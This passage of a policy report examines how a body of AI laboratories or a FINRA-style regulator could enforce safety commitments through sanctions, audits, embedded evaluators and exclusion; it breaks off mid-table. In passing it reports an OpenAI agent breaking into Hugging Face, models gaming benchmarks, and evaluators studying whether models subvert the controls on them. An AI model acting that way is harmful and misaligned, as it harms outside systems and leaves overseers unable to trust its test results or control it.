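Legitimacy may matter more to a laboratory's researchers, who stake part of their careers on the laboratory, than to its customers, who can switch to another model in a week. Vanessa Burbano, in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016), ran field experiments in two online labor markets and found that people asked for less pay when they learned that an employer was socially responsible. Temporary online work is very different from AI research, where a few people can command enormous salaries, but even a small effect would be expensive. If a laboratory employed 2,000 researchers at an average of $1 million a year and had to pay them 5 percent more after losing its good reputation, the loss would be $100 million a year, as much as the entire membership in the earlier worked example.

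AI researchers sometimes leave over safety. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024, complained publicly that safety had come second to products, and soon joined Anthropic. But he knew the company from the inside and didn't need a seal to judge how careful it was. OpenAI's staff also warned about its security months before the Hugging Face break-in, according to a New York Times report that Duball describes. A seal would matter more to applicants, who have to judge from outside, and perhaps most to those being recruited from a rival that still has one.

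Laboratories that are about to sell shares to the public have a different reason to avoid expulsion. American securities law requires a company to disclose risks that would matter to investors. Anthropic, for example, warns in its prospectus that it may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", Duball reports. A laboratory that had just been expelled for skipping safety tests might have to disclose that too. If it hoped to raise $50 billion and the news lowered its share price by 1 percent, it would raise $500 million less. Even a laboratory that expected the race to end soon would take that loss seriously, because it would come within months. The pressure would weaken after the sale, though later share sales and the value of employees' stock would preserve some of it.

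There is also some evidence that laboratories will make sacrifices for public confidence. OpenAI halted the release of a new model the day before the White House meeting. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company wanted to be able to make strong safety claims "so that people don't have a bunch of anxiety", according to Rugaber and colleagues. Such a delay can be a much greater sacrifice for a laboratory than a signature. However, OpenAI may have acted out of fear of lawsuits or another break-in, and no governance body had threatened to expel it.

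The remaining argument is that the steps in the Joint Commitment might later become law, as the document itself suggests. A laboratory that had already hired auditors and built controls would then have less to change, and legislators might be more willing to copy its methods than those of a laboratory with a record of broken promises. Federal legislation is a distant threat for now, because Trump opposes it and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, has described consensus in Congress as "elusive".

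A stricter law would burden careful laboratories as well as the one that provoked it. Suppose that new rules would cost each of five laboratories $100 million, and that one laboratory's broken promise makes those rules 10 percentage points more likely. That laboratory can expect to lose $10 million, and the other four can expect to lose $40 million in total. Together, the other four therefore have four times as much reason to enforce the promise as the first laboratory has to keep it.

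## Withholding access to the market

A laboratory that has lost its seal can still sell to every customer who doesn't ask for one. If the law also forbade it to sell without the governance body's approval, it would lose those customers too. This is the mildest form of exclusion that clearly threatens a company that takes in tens of billions of dollars a year, but it requires government backing. American securities brokers have worked under such a rule for decades, and most people who proposed an AI regulator in 2026 modeled it on FINRA, which oversees those brokers.

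### How FINRA can end a business

Federal law forbids a broker to trade securities with the public unless it belongs to a registered securities association, with a narrow exception for firms that trade only on an exchange they belong to. FINRA is the only association that general securities brokers can join, so a firm it expels cannot join another, and the SEC can sue the firm if it keeps trading. The law therefore reduces the outside option in the compliance condition to almost nothing.

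FINRA also has milder sanctions. It can fine a firm, make it repay customers or suspend it, and the firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court (Thomas, 2026, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*).

Stratton Oakmont, the brokerage in the film *The Wolf of Wall Street*, is probably the best-known firm to lose its membership. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, brought cases against it for years before expelling it in December 1996, and the firm closed. But employees of an expelled firm can often move to another brokerage unless FINRA has barred them personally.

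FINRA rarely expels firms. In 2018 it expelled 16 of about 3,600 firms, suspended 23, and imposed $61 million in fines, according to its published statistics. It acted against individuals much more often, barring 386 and suspending 472. Its largest fine up to 2021 was $57 million, which it imposed that year on Robinhood, a trading app. The fine equaled about three weeks of the company's 2020 revenue.

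Critics think FINRA goes easy on large firms, and *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) collects several of their complaints. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favoring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect, and whistleblowers say it does little about problem brokers at firms such as JPMorgan Chase. Brad Bennett, who once ran its enforcement department, said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" as a warning to investors, but it labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises lawyers in securities cases, found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label, partly because of their ties to brokers from expelled firms.

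SLCG makes its money from disputes with brokers, and Warren is a longtime critic of Wall Street, so neither is neutral. But Bennett's complaint is hard to dismiss, given his old job. It matters for AI because frontier laboratories have more in common with JPMorgan Chase than with a small brokerage. FINRA can expel 16 firms out of 3,600 without most investors noticing. Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, and closing one might cut off hundreds of millions of users. FINRA's record is good evidence that a private body can put small firms out of business, but FINRA has never expelled a firm as important to its market as OpenAI is to AI.

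### What a laboratory would lose

A regulator could suspend one model without closing the company. If a laboratory with revenue of $50 billion a year earned half of it from its newest model, a month's suspension would cost it about $2.1 billion, less whatever it earned from customers who switched to its older models. With the 20 percent chance of punishment from the earlier example, its expected loss would be about $420 million. Deterring a breach that saves the company $500 million, or 1 percent of its revenue, would take a suspension of a little over five weeks.

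The loss also comes quickly. A suspension takes away sales in the weeks when a new model is most valuable, which should worry both patient and impatient laboratories.

A ban on selling unapproved models has another advantage, which is that anyone can see a breach, because a model on sale without a certificate is public. If the regulator noticed every such release and acted on 40 percent of them, the expected loss from a month's suspension would double to about $830 million. (A laboratory could still cheat on the tests that earn the certificate, which is much harder to see.)

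The ban works less well on models that a laboratory uses only internally. A suspended laboratory could keep using its new model to write code and run experiments for the next one, so it might lose a month's revenue but keep its lead in research.

### Five versions of an AI regulator

In April 2026, Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed a supervised self-regulatory organization for AI. Congress would require every company above a certain size to join, and a new federal agency would recognize the Frontier Model Forum as the body that writes the rules. In his main example, a model scores above a threshold on a test of biological risk, and the laboratory releases it without completing the further tests the rules require. The Forum could then suspend the model and fine the company, and the agency could sue if the Forum did nothing. In extreme cases, the company could lose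 its right to operate.

By July, Thomas had moved the heaviest penalties from the industry's self-regulatory organization (SRO) to the federal supervisor. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026), the SRO examines laboratories and imposes lighter sanctions, such as extra testing for a borderline model or closer monitoring of a repeat offender. The federal supervisor handles major violations that call for a suspension or a large fine. The July version no longer mentions banning a company outright, but it requires every model, including those for internal use only, to pass safety tests before deployment. Thomas would also let the SRO license the safety officers who sign off on those tests. Revoking one person's license would be far easier than suspending a model that thousands of businesses rely on, and FINRA's figures suggest that regulators are much more willing to do it.

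Google had published its own framework in June, adopting FINRA's structure and calling the body a "FARO". Thomas found broad agreement among the proposals that models should have to meet standards before release. But he wrote that they did not explain who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules or contested a decision. Such a body might have great power over the market or hardly any, depending on those details.

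Under the plan Hassabis published in July as a personal essay, companies could at first choose whether to submit their models for testing about 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before it could be distributed in the United States. Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* says the tests would look for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) says the testing body could also slow the industry down if necessary.

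In the first phase, a laboratory that refuses the tests loses little beyond some goodwill. It can also threaten the body, which depends on companies for access to their models. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that companies now grant testers access at their own discretion, one release at a time, so a laboratory that disliked its results could withhold its next model.

Much therefore depends on who decides that the tests work. If the laboratories had a say, they could keep postponing the phase in which a breach would have consequences for them. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs an AI safety nonprofit, accepted that there were practical reasons to start with voluntary tests but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory ones, Kahn reports. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the plan, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful, but this praise does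 not commit any of them to its second phase.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the remaining plan, for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. In July, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it and President Trump had not seen it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). AI companies would set the standards with help from Wall Street firms that were worried about cyberattacks. Officials had not settled what tests the regulator would run, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do.

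| Proposal | What a laboratory could lose by breaking the rules | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April | Sales of the model, fines, and in extreme cases the right to operate | Needs a law that Congress has not passed |
| Google, June | Not spelled out, by Thomas's account | No federal body exists |
| Hassabis, first phase | Some goodwill | Three laboratories are planning a body without a federal supervisor |
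| Hassabis, second phase | Distribution in the United States | Not begun |
| Bessent, July | Not settled | Not adopted |
| Thomas, July | Sales of the model, fines, and perhaps a safety officer's license | Needs a law that Congress has not passed |

The White House's stalled draft order seems to have grown out of Bessent's plan. Chris Fall resigned in July after about three months as head of CAISI, the government's testing center. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. This turnover is a poor start for Thomas's proposal to build his supervising agency out of CAISI. The FINRA idea survives only in the laboratories' planned Standards Authority.

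### The bills in the Senate

On September 29, the day of the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner sought the Senate's unanimous consent for a bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. A single objection blocks such a request, and Ted Cruz of Texas objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*), so the defeat shows little about how a majority would have voted. Warner promised to keep pushing the bill but expected Congress to be away until after the November elections.

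Another group of senators had been discussing a bill that would come closer to FINRA's power. It would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that those talks had also stalled by the end of September. In December, AI bills were still in committee and members of Congress were looking ahead to the new session in January, according to *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (Newsweek, 2026). Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so Warner would have to reintroduce his.

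Some bills would enforce mandatory review with fines, which do not necessarily keep a model off the market. Warner's earlier bill, from July, would require developers to give the National Security Agency a frontier model's weights at least 21 days before release. A company that failed to do so would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill would put the Department of Energy in charge of testing and set a minimum fine of $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

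In the example above, the new model brings in about $68 million a day. A laboratory that paid Hawley's minimum fine would keep more than 98 percent of that, and one that paid Warner's would lose a negligible share. Courts or officials could set higher fines, but at the minimum rates both penalties work more like a fee for selling without review. An order to stop selling would cost the laboratory nearly 70 times as much as Hawley's minimum fine.

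### The shutdown of Fable 5

The government can already shut out a leading model without any of these laws. In June 2026, after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the company's best models. Anthropic then temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5, probably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. Under similar pressure, OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model before releasing it. By the end of July the government had lifted both sets of restrictions after informal negotiations, according to Thomas.

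This case shows that a frontier laboratory will take its best product off the market when a government uses its legal powers, which is evidence against the view that nobody could exclude such a company. It also shows that improvising has the advantage of speed. FINRA's appeals can take a long time, and a model that helps people attack power stations could do its damage before an appeal was decided.

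The episode was a poor model for enforcing safety rules, though, because there seems to have been no published standard for laboratories to follow. Both companies called the government's moves excessive for the safety problems that officials had found, and without such a standard nobody could judge who was right.

The uncertainty weakens deterrence. Suppose officials block 15 percent of releases by careless laboratories and 10 percent of releases by careful ones, and each block lasts a month and costs the laboratory $2.1 billion. A careless laboratory then expects to lose $315 million per release and a careful one $210 million, so being careful saves $105 million. If clear rules let officials avoid blocking any careful releases while still blocking 15 percent of careless ones, being careful would save $315 million, three times as much.

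Improvised exclusion also harms customers. A foreign bank that had built its systems on Fable 5 learned that its supplier could disappear at short notice, a good reason to keep a second supplier in another country. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a cheaper rival to the leading American models, and David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, blamed America for "tying itself in knots". The shutdown may have made some customers more willing to try K3, though it can't have caused Moonshot to train a strong model. Silicon Valley's complaints about such surprises were one reason the White House considered Bessent's plan.

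### Refusing to buy, and refusing to host

A government can also refuse to buy from laboratories that break the rules. Thomas suggested in July that, once CAISI had approved the SRO's standards, the president make compliance with them a condition of selling AI to federal agencies. A president can do this without Congress. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met two "unbiased AI principles", under contracts that would make a vendor pay to remove its model if the vendor broke the terms. But whoever controls the purchasing conditions can use them for purposes other than safety, as Trump did to address political bias in chatbots, and the next president can drop them.

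The direct loss to a leading laboratory would be small. In 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, about a day and a half of OpenAI's current revenue. But laboratories seem to value federal customers for more than the money, since OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to agencies that year for a dollar. The condition would hurt more if it also covered contractors, because an aircraft manufacturer that used only certified models on its military work might not want to pay for different models in the rest of the company.

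Large private customers could do much more. If the banks, hospitals and other businesses that insisted on a certificate accounted for a tenth of a laboratory's $50 billion annual revenue, losing the certificate would cost it up to $5 billion a year. Under the compliance condition, a patient laboratory would spend up to about $3.2 billion a year to keep the certificate, and an impatient one up to about $830 million. Either sum would cover a rule that costs 1 percent of revenue, or $500 million a year. Getting customers to insist is difficult because a bank that buys a slightly better uncertified model gets all the benefit, while most of the danger falls on other people. Banks have a stronger motive to insist when the danger is a cyberattack on themselves, which may be why Wall Street took an interest in Bessent's plan.

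**Cloud providers** can stop a company from operating if it has nowhere else to run its software. In January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with Trump's supporters, because of violent posts. Parler was offline for about a month until it found another host. A frontier laboratory needs far more computing power than Parler did and would struggle to replace a large supplier that quickly.

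But the suppliers have strong reasons not to cut a laboratory off. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and sell it computing power, and Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI. Cutting off these laboratories would hurt the suppliers' own businesses, and Google is unlikely to cut off its own laboratory. Cloud companies that agreed to refuse a customer might also break competition law. Thomas's July plan would avoid part of this problem through a statute forbidding cloud hosts to offer foreign models that the SRO had not certified.

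### Licensing under another name

The Trump administration has repeatedly said that it does not want to license AI models. But the mandatory certificate in the FINRA plans is in practice a license, because a company could not release a model until a body approved it, regardless of who employs the examiners. A private license may well be better than a public one. Sacks had generally opposed anything that looked like licensing, yet he thought Hassabis's idea had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation.

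The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, argues that the private version may eventually come under government control, as happened with stock exchanges. When Congress set up the modern system of securities regulation in 1934, it left the exchanges to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door", loaded but with the hope of never using it. After the exchanges proved unreliable at policing themselves, Congress gave the SEC much more power over their rules and disciplinary decisions in 1975. Cato expects a similar shift in AI because courts are wary of letting a private body shut a company out of its market without government review. A federal appeals court has already doubted that FINRA can expel a firm before the SEC has reviewed the case.

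Cato would divide the work among several private bodies, each testing models for particular dangers. One for cyberattacks would answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and another for biological risks would answer to the health department. Any decision to exclude a laboratory from the market would stay with a federal agency or take effect only after a prompt independent review. This arrangement would probably survive a legal challenge more easily than a single powerful SRO. The testers might compete by being lenient, as the certifiers in Ball's plan might, and Cato relies on a common federal minimum standard to prevent that.

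Licensing can also protect established companies from new ones. Thomas thinks this is a minor danger in AI, since training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars and compliance would add little. He may be right about the cost of tests, but established companies could still write the rules to suit themselves. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and Thomas would likewise give independent members a majority of two or three.

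A better objection is that the tests may be unreliable. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. Models become too capable for the benchmarks to measure, testers often fail to report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate may mean little once the company changes the model. Such errors do limited harm when the penalty is a bad score, but they matter far more when a wrong result can keep a safe model off the market for a month or let a dangerous one on. This is a good argument for beginning with voluntary tests, as Hassabis proposed, provided that somebody other than the laboratories decides when the voluntary phase ends.

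Unlike the critics of licensing, Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, argues that self-regulation cannot replace public oversight. He made this argument in a September 2026 paper for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive research organization. FINRA's history gives his view a good deal of support, because even with a federal supervisor, that SRO has drawn complaints of leniency toward its largest members. Thomas could reply that his SRO would add to public oversight, because the supervising agency could overrule it, punish it for inaction and prosecute laboratories directly. Thomas also argues that a purely public regulator might not understand the models it was judging, because Congress rarely lets an agency pay the $1 million a year that a good AI engineer can earn.

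Steele's conclusion is much harder to rebut in the case of the laboratories' planned Standards Authority. FINRA has legal backing and an annual budget of $1.3 billion. The Standards Authority would have to discipline some of the largest companies in the world without legal backing.

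## Finding a breach and deciding on exclusion

The Standards Authority would therefore have to persuade its own members that an offender deserved its punishment. Its staff would need a rule precise enough to show when a laboratory has broken it, evidence of the breach, and a finding that others can trust. The laboratory should get a chance to answer and to repair the damage before it faces sanctions, which should start mild, with exclusion as the last step. It should also know from the start how it could be readmitted.

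### A rule precise enough to break

A rule that members must "test their models responsibly" is useless for enforcement, since every laboratory can claim to have done so. A better rule would require a laboratory to run a named test for biological risks on the version it intends to release, and to give the staff the results at least 14 days before release. It would also need to cover later changes, because a laboratory could retrain the model after passing the test.

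Few safety claims today are precise enough to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing has got ahead of the science, because companies don't make standardized claims about risk that anyone could verify or falsify. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. A good benchmark score may mean only that training taught the model to game the benchmark.

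Even a company's own thresholds can be hard to apply. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A governance body would struggle to justify expelling a member when a breach was only plausible.

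The body that decides on exclusion would do better to enforce rules about procedure, because its staff can establish whether a laboratory ran a test much more easily than whether a model is safe. But a laboratory can follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model.

### Which breaches outsiders can see

Anyone can see that a company has not published a safety framework by the deadline, or that it is selling a model without a required certificate. A missing incident report is harder to spot, because an outsider has to know that there was an incident. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face could raise the alarm, but there is no outside victim to do so when an agent misbehaves only on the laboratory's own computers.

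Misuse of an unreleased model is almost invisible from outside, because a laboratory may use the model for months to write code and run experiments before anyone else can test it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the laboratory's own controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where it runs the model.

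Outsiders also struggle to tell whether a laboratory has tuned a model to pass a test. If the laboratory trained the model on questions very similar to the official ones, the public sees only a good score. The body could test the model on new questions, and a sharp drop in its score would be suspicious, but proof would probably have to come from the training data.

Rival companies have already let the same outsider examine their unreleased models. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Participation was voluntary, so a laboratory with something to hide could have declined.

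### How much an audit can establish

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. For a governance body, they would mean roughly this:

| Level | How the auditors work | What the body could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | They rely heavily on information from the company and mostly examine a particular system. | The model that the auditors saw passed or failed a test. |
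| AAL-2 | They see more private information, rely less on the company's word and look at the company as a whole. | The company's records and practices match its claims. |
| AAL-3 | They take fewer assumptions for granted, across all the relevant systems and processes. | A serious breach is unlikely to have escaped them. |
| AAL-4 | They can rule out significant deception by the company. | The company is not hiding a serious breach. |

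Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Many of the paper's contributors work for organizations that evaluate or audit AI, including METR and Apollo, so they have an interest in more auditing. But they acknowledge that nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, the upper half of their scale, and that these levels still need research.

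This matters more for clearing a laboratory than for punishing one. Even a modest audit can prove a breach with a single authentic record of a skipped test, but proving that a laboratory has skipped no tests would take something like AAL-4. A governance body should therefore be careful about what it certifies. The certificate also needs an expiry rule, since Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems.

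They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that can revoke an auditor's accreditation, and standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The two companies have carried this out very differently.

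Anthropic brought in six METR employees in October. They have company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories it set in advance, but it decides which passages fall into them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about its safety work is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

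In November METR published its study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

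That is a reasonable compromise for the public, but a disciplinary panel could not fairly expel a laboratory on evidence the panel was not allowed to read. Anthropic also could not be expected to give its research secrets to a panel of competitors. The body would need a panel of outsiders, bound to secrecy, who could see the full file.

OpenAI started from stricter terms. In November 2025, its contracts still required outside testers to get its written approval before publishing anything, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). A year later, it named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning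 run, and the start-up Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.

These assessors can publish their findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), do not allow a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can at least disclose the refusal.

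Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* shows a more serious gap. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders know least about. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access.

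Critics think this falls well short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might keep Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

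Anthropic's arrangement is better, but it has the same foundation. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has, and that an accounting firm with METR's social ties to AI companies would have to step aside. A governance body could address the first problem by making inside access for evaluators a condition of membership. A laboratory that shut its evaluators out would then be committing a breach that is easy to prove.

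A legislature can make audits a legal duty, which a developer can't avoid by ending a contract. Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's new verification organizations, by contrast, examine only companies that choose to hire them. If members had to give the body their Illinois audits, it would have a regular source of evidence, though the evidence might be old. If a developer skipped a test in February, an auditor who visits every January might not discover it for eleven months, and by then the model might be obsolete.

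### Why one flag is not a finding

Suppose that a laboratory has broken a rule in 2 percent of the body's reviews. The staff catch 80 percent of breaches but also wrongly flag 5 percent of compliant laboratories. In 1,000 reviews, they will flag 16 of the 20 laboratories that broke a rule and 49 of the 980 that complied. About 75 percent of the flagged laboratories (49 of 65) will be innocent.

If the body expelled a laboratory at every flag, a laboratory that always complied and was reviewed once a year would have a 40 percent chance of expulsion within ten years. A flag should therefore start an inquiry. If the inquiry is as accurate as the review and its mistakes are unrelated to the review's, it would confirm about 13 of the 16 real breaches and only two or three of the 49 false alarms, so the share of false alarms would fall to 16 percent. The compliant laboratory's chance of expulsion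 within ten years would fall to 2.5 percent.

The inquiry lets some offenders go, so the body catches 64 percent of breaches instead of 80. This need not weaken the threat, because the inquiry also reduces mistaken expulsions. That makes good behavior more rewarding, as clearer rules for government bans do. If membership is worth $100 million a year, the patient laboratory from the earlier examples would spend up to $82 million a year on compliance if the body expelled at the first flag, and up to $85 million if it inquired first. For the impatient laboratory, the inquiry would lower the limit from $42 million to $39 million.

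Running the same test twice would not rule out a false alarm, because if some oddity of the model set off the first alarm, it will probably set off the next one too. The inquiry should use a different kind of evidence, such as test records, computer logs and interviews.

A flag also becomes less reliable as the rule prevents more breaches. If laboratories broke the rule in only 1 percent of reviews, 86 percent of the laboratories flagged would be innocent.

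### A chance to answer and repair

Even after the inquiry, about one in six of the remaining suspects is innocent, so the body should hear from them before it decides. It should send each laboratory the rule at issue, the evidence and a deadline for a reply. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. Courts may require more from a body with power over the market.

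An earlier review shows how a laboratory can correct an inadequate report. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) judged the evidence inadequate. It criticized the small sample and the wording of a survey Anthropic had relied on, which asked staff how they used the model. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR then reviewed planned corrections and published both its original and its updated assessment, so Anthropic could improve the report while the first version's shortcomings remained public.

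METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, partly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. A governance body should likewise distinguish between a bad argument that a model is safe and a model that is dangerous. If only the argument is bad, the body should usually give the laboratory a deadline to produce a better one. But METR could not have sanctioned Anthropic for ignoring it.

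If a released model may be helping people make weapons, the body could suspend the model's certificate immediately, before the laboratory replies, while staff investigate. The suspension should last only days, because most laboratories are innocent when first flagged.

### Graded sanctions

Elinor Ostrom, in *Governing the Commons* (1990), studied communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems for generations. The lasting ones tended to punish a first offense lightly and repeated or serious offenses more severely. A light penalty shows the offender that others have noticed, without driving away somebody who made a mistake. A charter for AI laboratories might use a scale like this:

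| Finding | Sanction | How the laboratory ends it |
|---|---|---|
| A late or incomplete report | Private warning with a deadline | File the report |
| A missed deadline after a warning | Public notice and loss of its vote | File the report and explain the delay |
| A release without the required test | Suspension of the certificate and of access to shared facilities | Run the test, give the staff the results and serve a minimum term |
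| Falsified evidence, or repeated skipped tests | Expulsion | Apply for readmission |

The scale should not begin with a warning for every offense. If the first breach brings only a warning, a laboratory that cares only about money will cheat until the body catches it, which takes five years on average in the earlier example.

If the first breach instead carries a real penalty, that penalty would have to be about $222 million to deter the patient laboratory from skipping a test that saves it $40 million a year. If inside evaluators raised the chance of punishment to 80 percent, $56 million would be enough, which is about what the laboratory would lose in seven months without its membership. Mild sanctions therefore depend on good detection. A private warning is suitable for a late report because reporting late saves the laboratory almost nothing.

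### Designing the exclusion

Hathaway and Shapiro identify five choices that treaty organizations make when they design an exclusion, and a body enforcing rules on AI laboratories would face all five.

- Exclusion can be mandatory or optional. If it is optional, each member decides whether to keep sending warnings to the offender. Hathaway and Shapiro associate mandatory exclusion with cases where it is costly to those who carry it out, as it would be if the offender supplied the most valuable reports.
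- The members can act on their own judgment or wait for a tribunal. A tribunal is most useful when exclusion is too attractive, and it would be attractive to laboratories that hoped to win the offender's customers.
- The response can be in kind, so that a laboratory that stops sharing attack reports stops receiving them. This makes no sense for a skipped safety test, because the others would have to skip their own tests and endanger the public. They should withhold something else, such as the certificate.
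- The sanction can be proportional to the breach. Antigua could suspend obligations to the United States only up to a fixed annual sum. This restrains vindictive rivals, but a penalty equal to what the offender saved won't deter it if most breaches go undetected.
- Only the injured party may act, or everyone may. If one laboratory withholds a warning from another, the victim can respond. A skipped test injures no particular member, so nobody would respond unless all of them had to.

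When a laboratory skips a test, the best approach is probably to have an independent panel decide whether it committed a breach and, if so, to require all members to exclude it. The panel limits members' power to punish a competitor unfairly, and the requirement limits their power to spare a useful partner. The penalty should be several times what the laboratory saved by skipping the test, up to a ceiling set in the charter.

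Exclusion need not cover every benefit. In some Japanese villages, neighbors who ostracized a household still helped it with fires and funerals. Similarly, an excluded laboratory could still receive urgent warnings about attacks.

### The way back in

If expulsion is permanent, an expelled laboratory gains nothing from the body by obeying its rules, and the body loses its influence over a developer it has just judged careless. But easy readmission weakens the threat of expulsion. If the patient laboratory could return after three years on its old terms, the most it would spend on compliance would fall from $64 million a year to $33 million.

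The body could recover some of that difference by requiring a laboratory to do more than wait out its exclusion. A returning laboratory might have to complete the tests it skipped, pass an AAL-2 audit and let evaluators work inside the company for its first year back. The body could restore access to its testing facilities first, to help with the repairs. It could then restore the certificate after the audit, and the vote last.

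A laboratory that the body expelled by mistake should not have to meet any of these conditions. The body should restore the laboratory's benefits at once and publish the correction as prominently as the expulsion. Even then, customers who left in the meantime may not come back.

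## Whether members would exclude one of their own

Even after a fair inquiry has proved a breach, the other members may prefer to do nothing, because they also lose something by excluding the offender. Their choice determines q in the compliance condition, the chance that a proven breach leads to exclusion. The worked example put q at 40 percent.

### What exclusion costs the other members and what it gains them

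If the members expel a laboratory that skipped a test, they can lose in five ways:

- They have to cover the offender's fees or run a smaller body.
- They stop receiving the offender's reports about attacks.
- Their certificate loses value, because fewer customers will insist on it if the maker of a leading model doesn't have one.
- They free a rival from the rules, so it can release a model while they are still waiting for test results.
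- They may damage their own contracts, since some of them invest in rivals and sell them computing power. Expulsion does not cancel such deals, but a laboratory that loses sales is worth less to its investors, and it may take its business to another supplier.

In return, the members keep a rule that still deters violations, and they win some of the offender's customers. Expelling an innocent laboratory wins customers just as well, but it does not help deter violations.

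The figures below are invented. They show the yearly effect on all the other members together, in millions of dollars.

| | Large laboratory | Medium laboratory | Small laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
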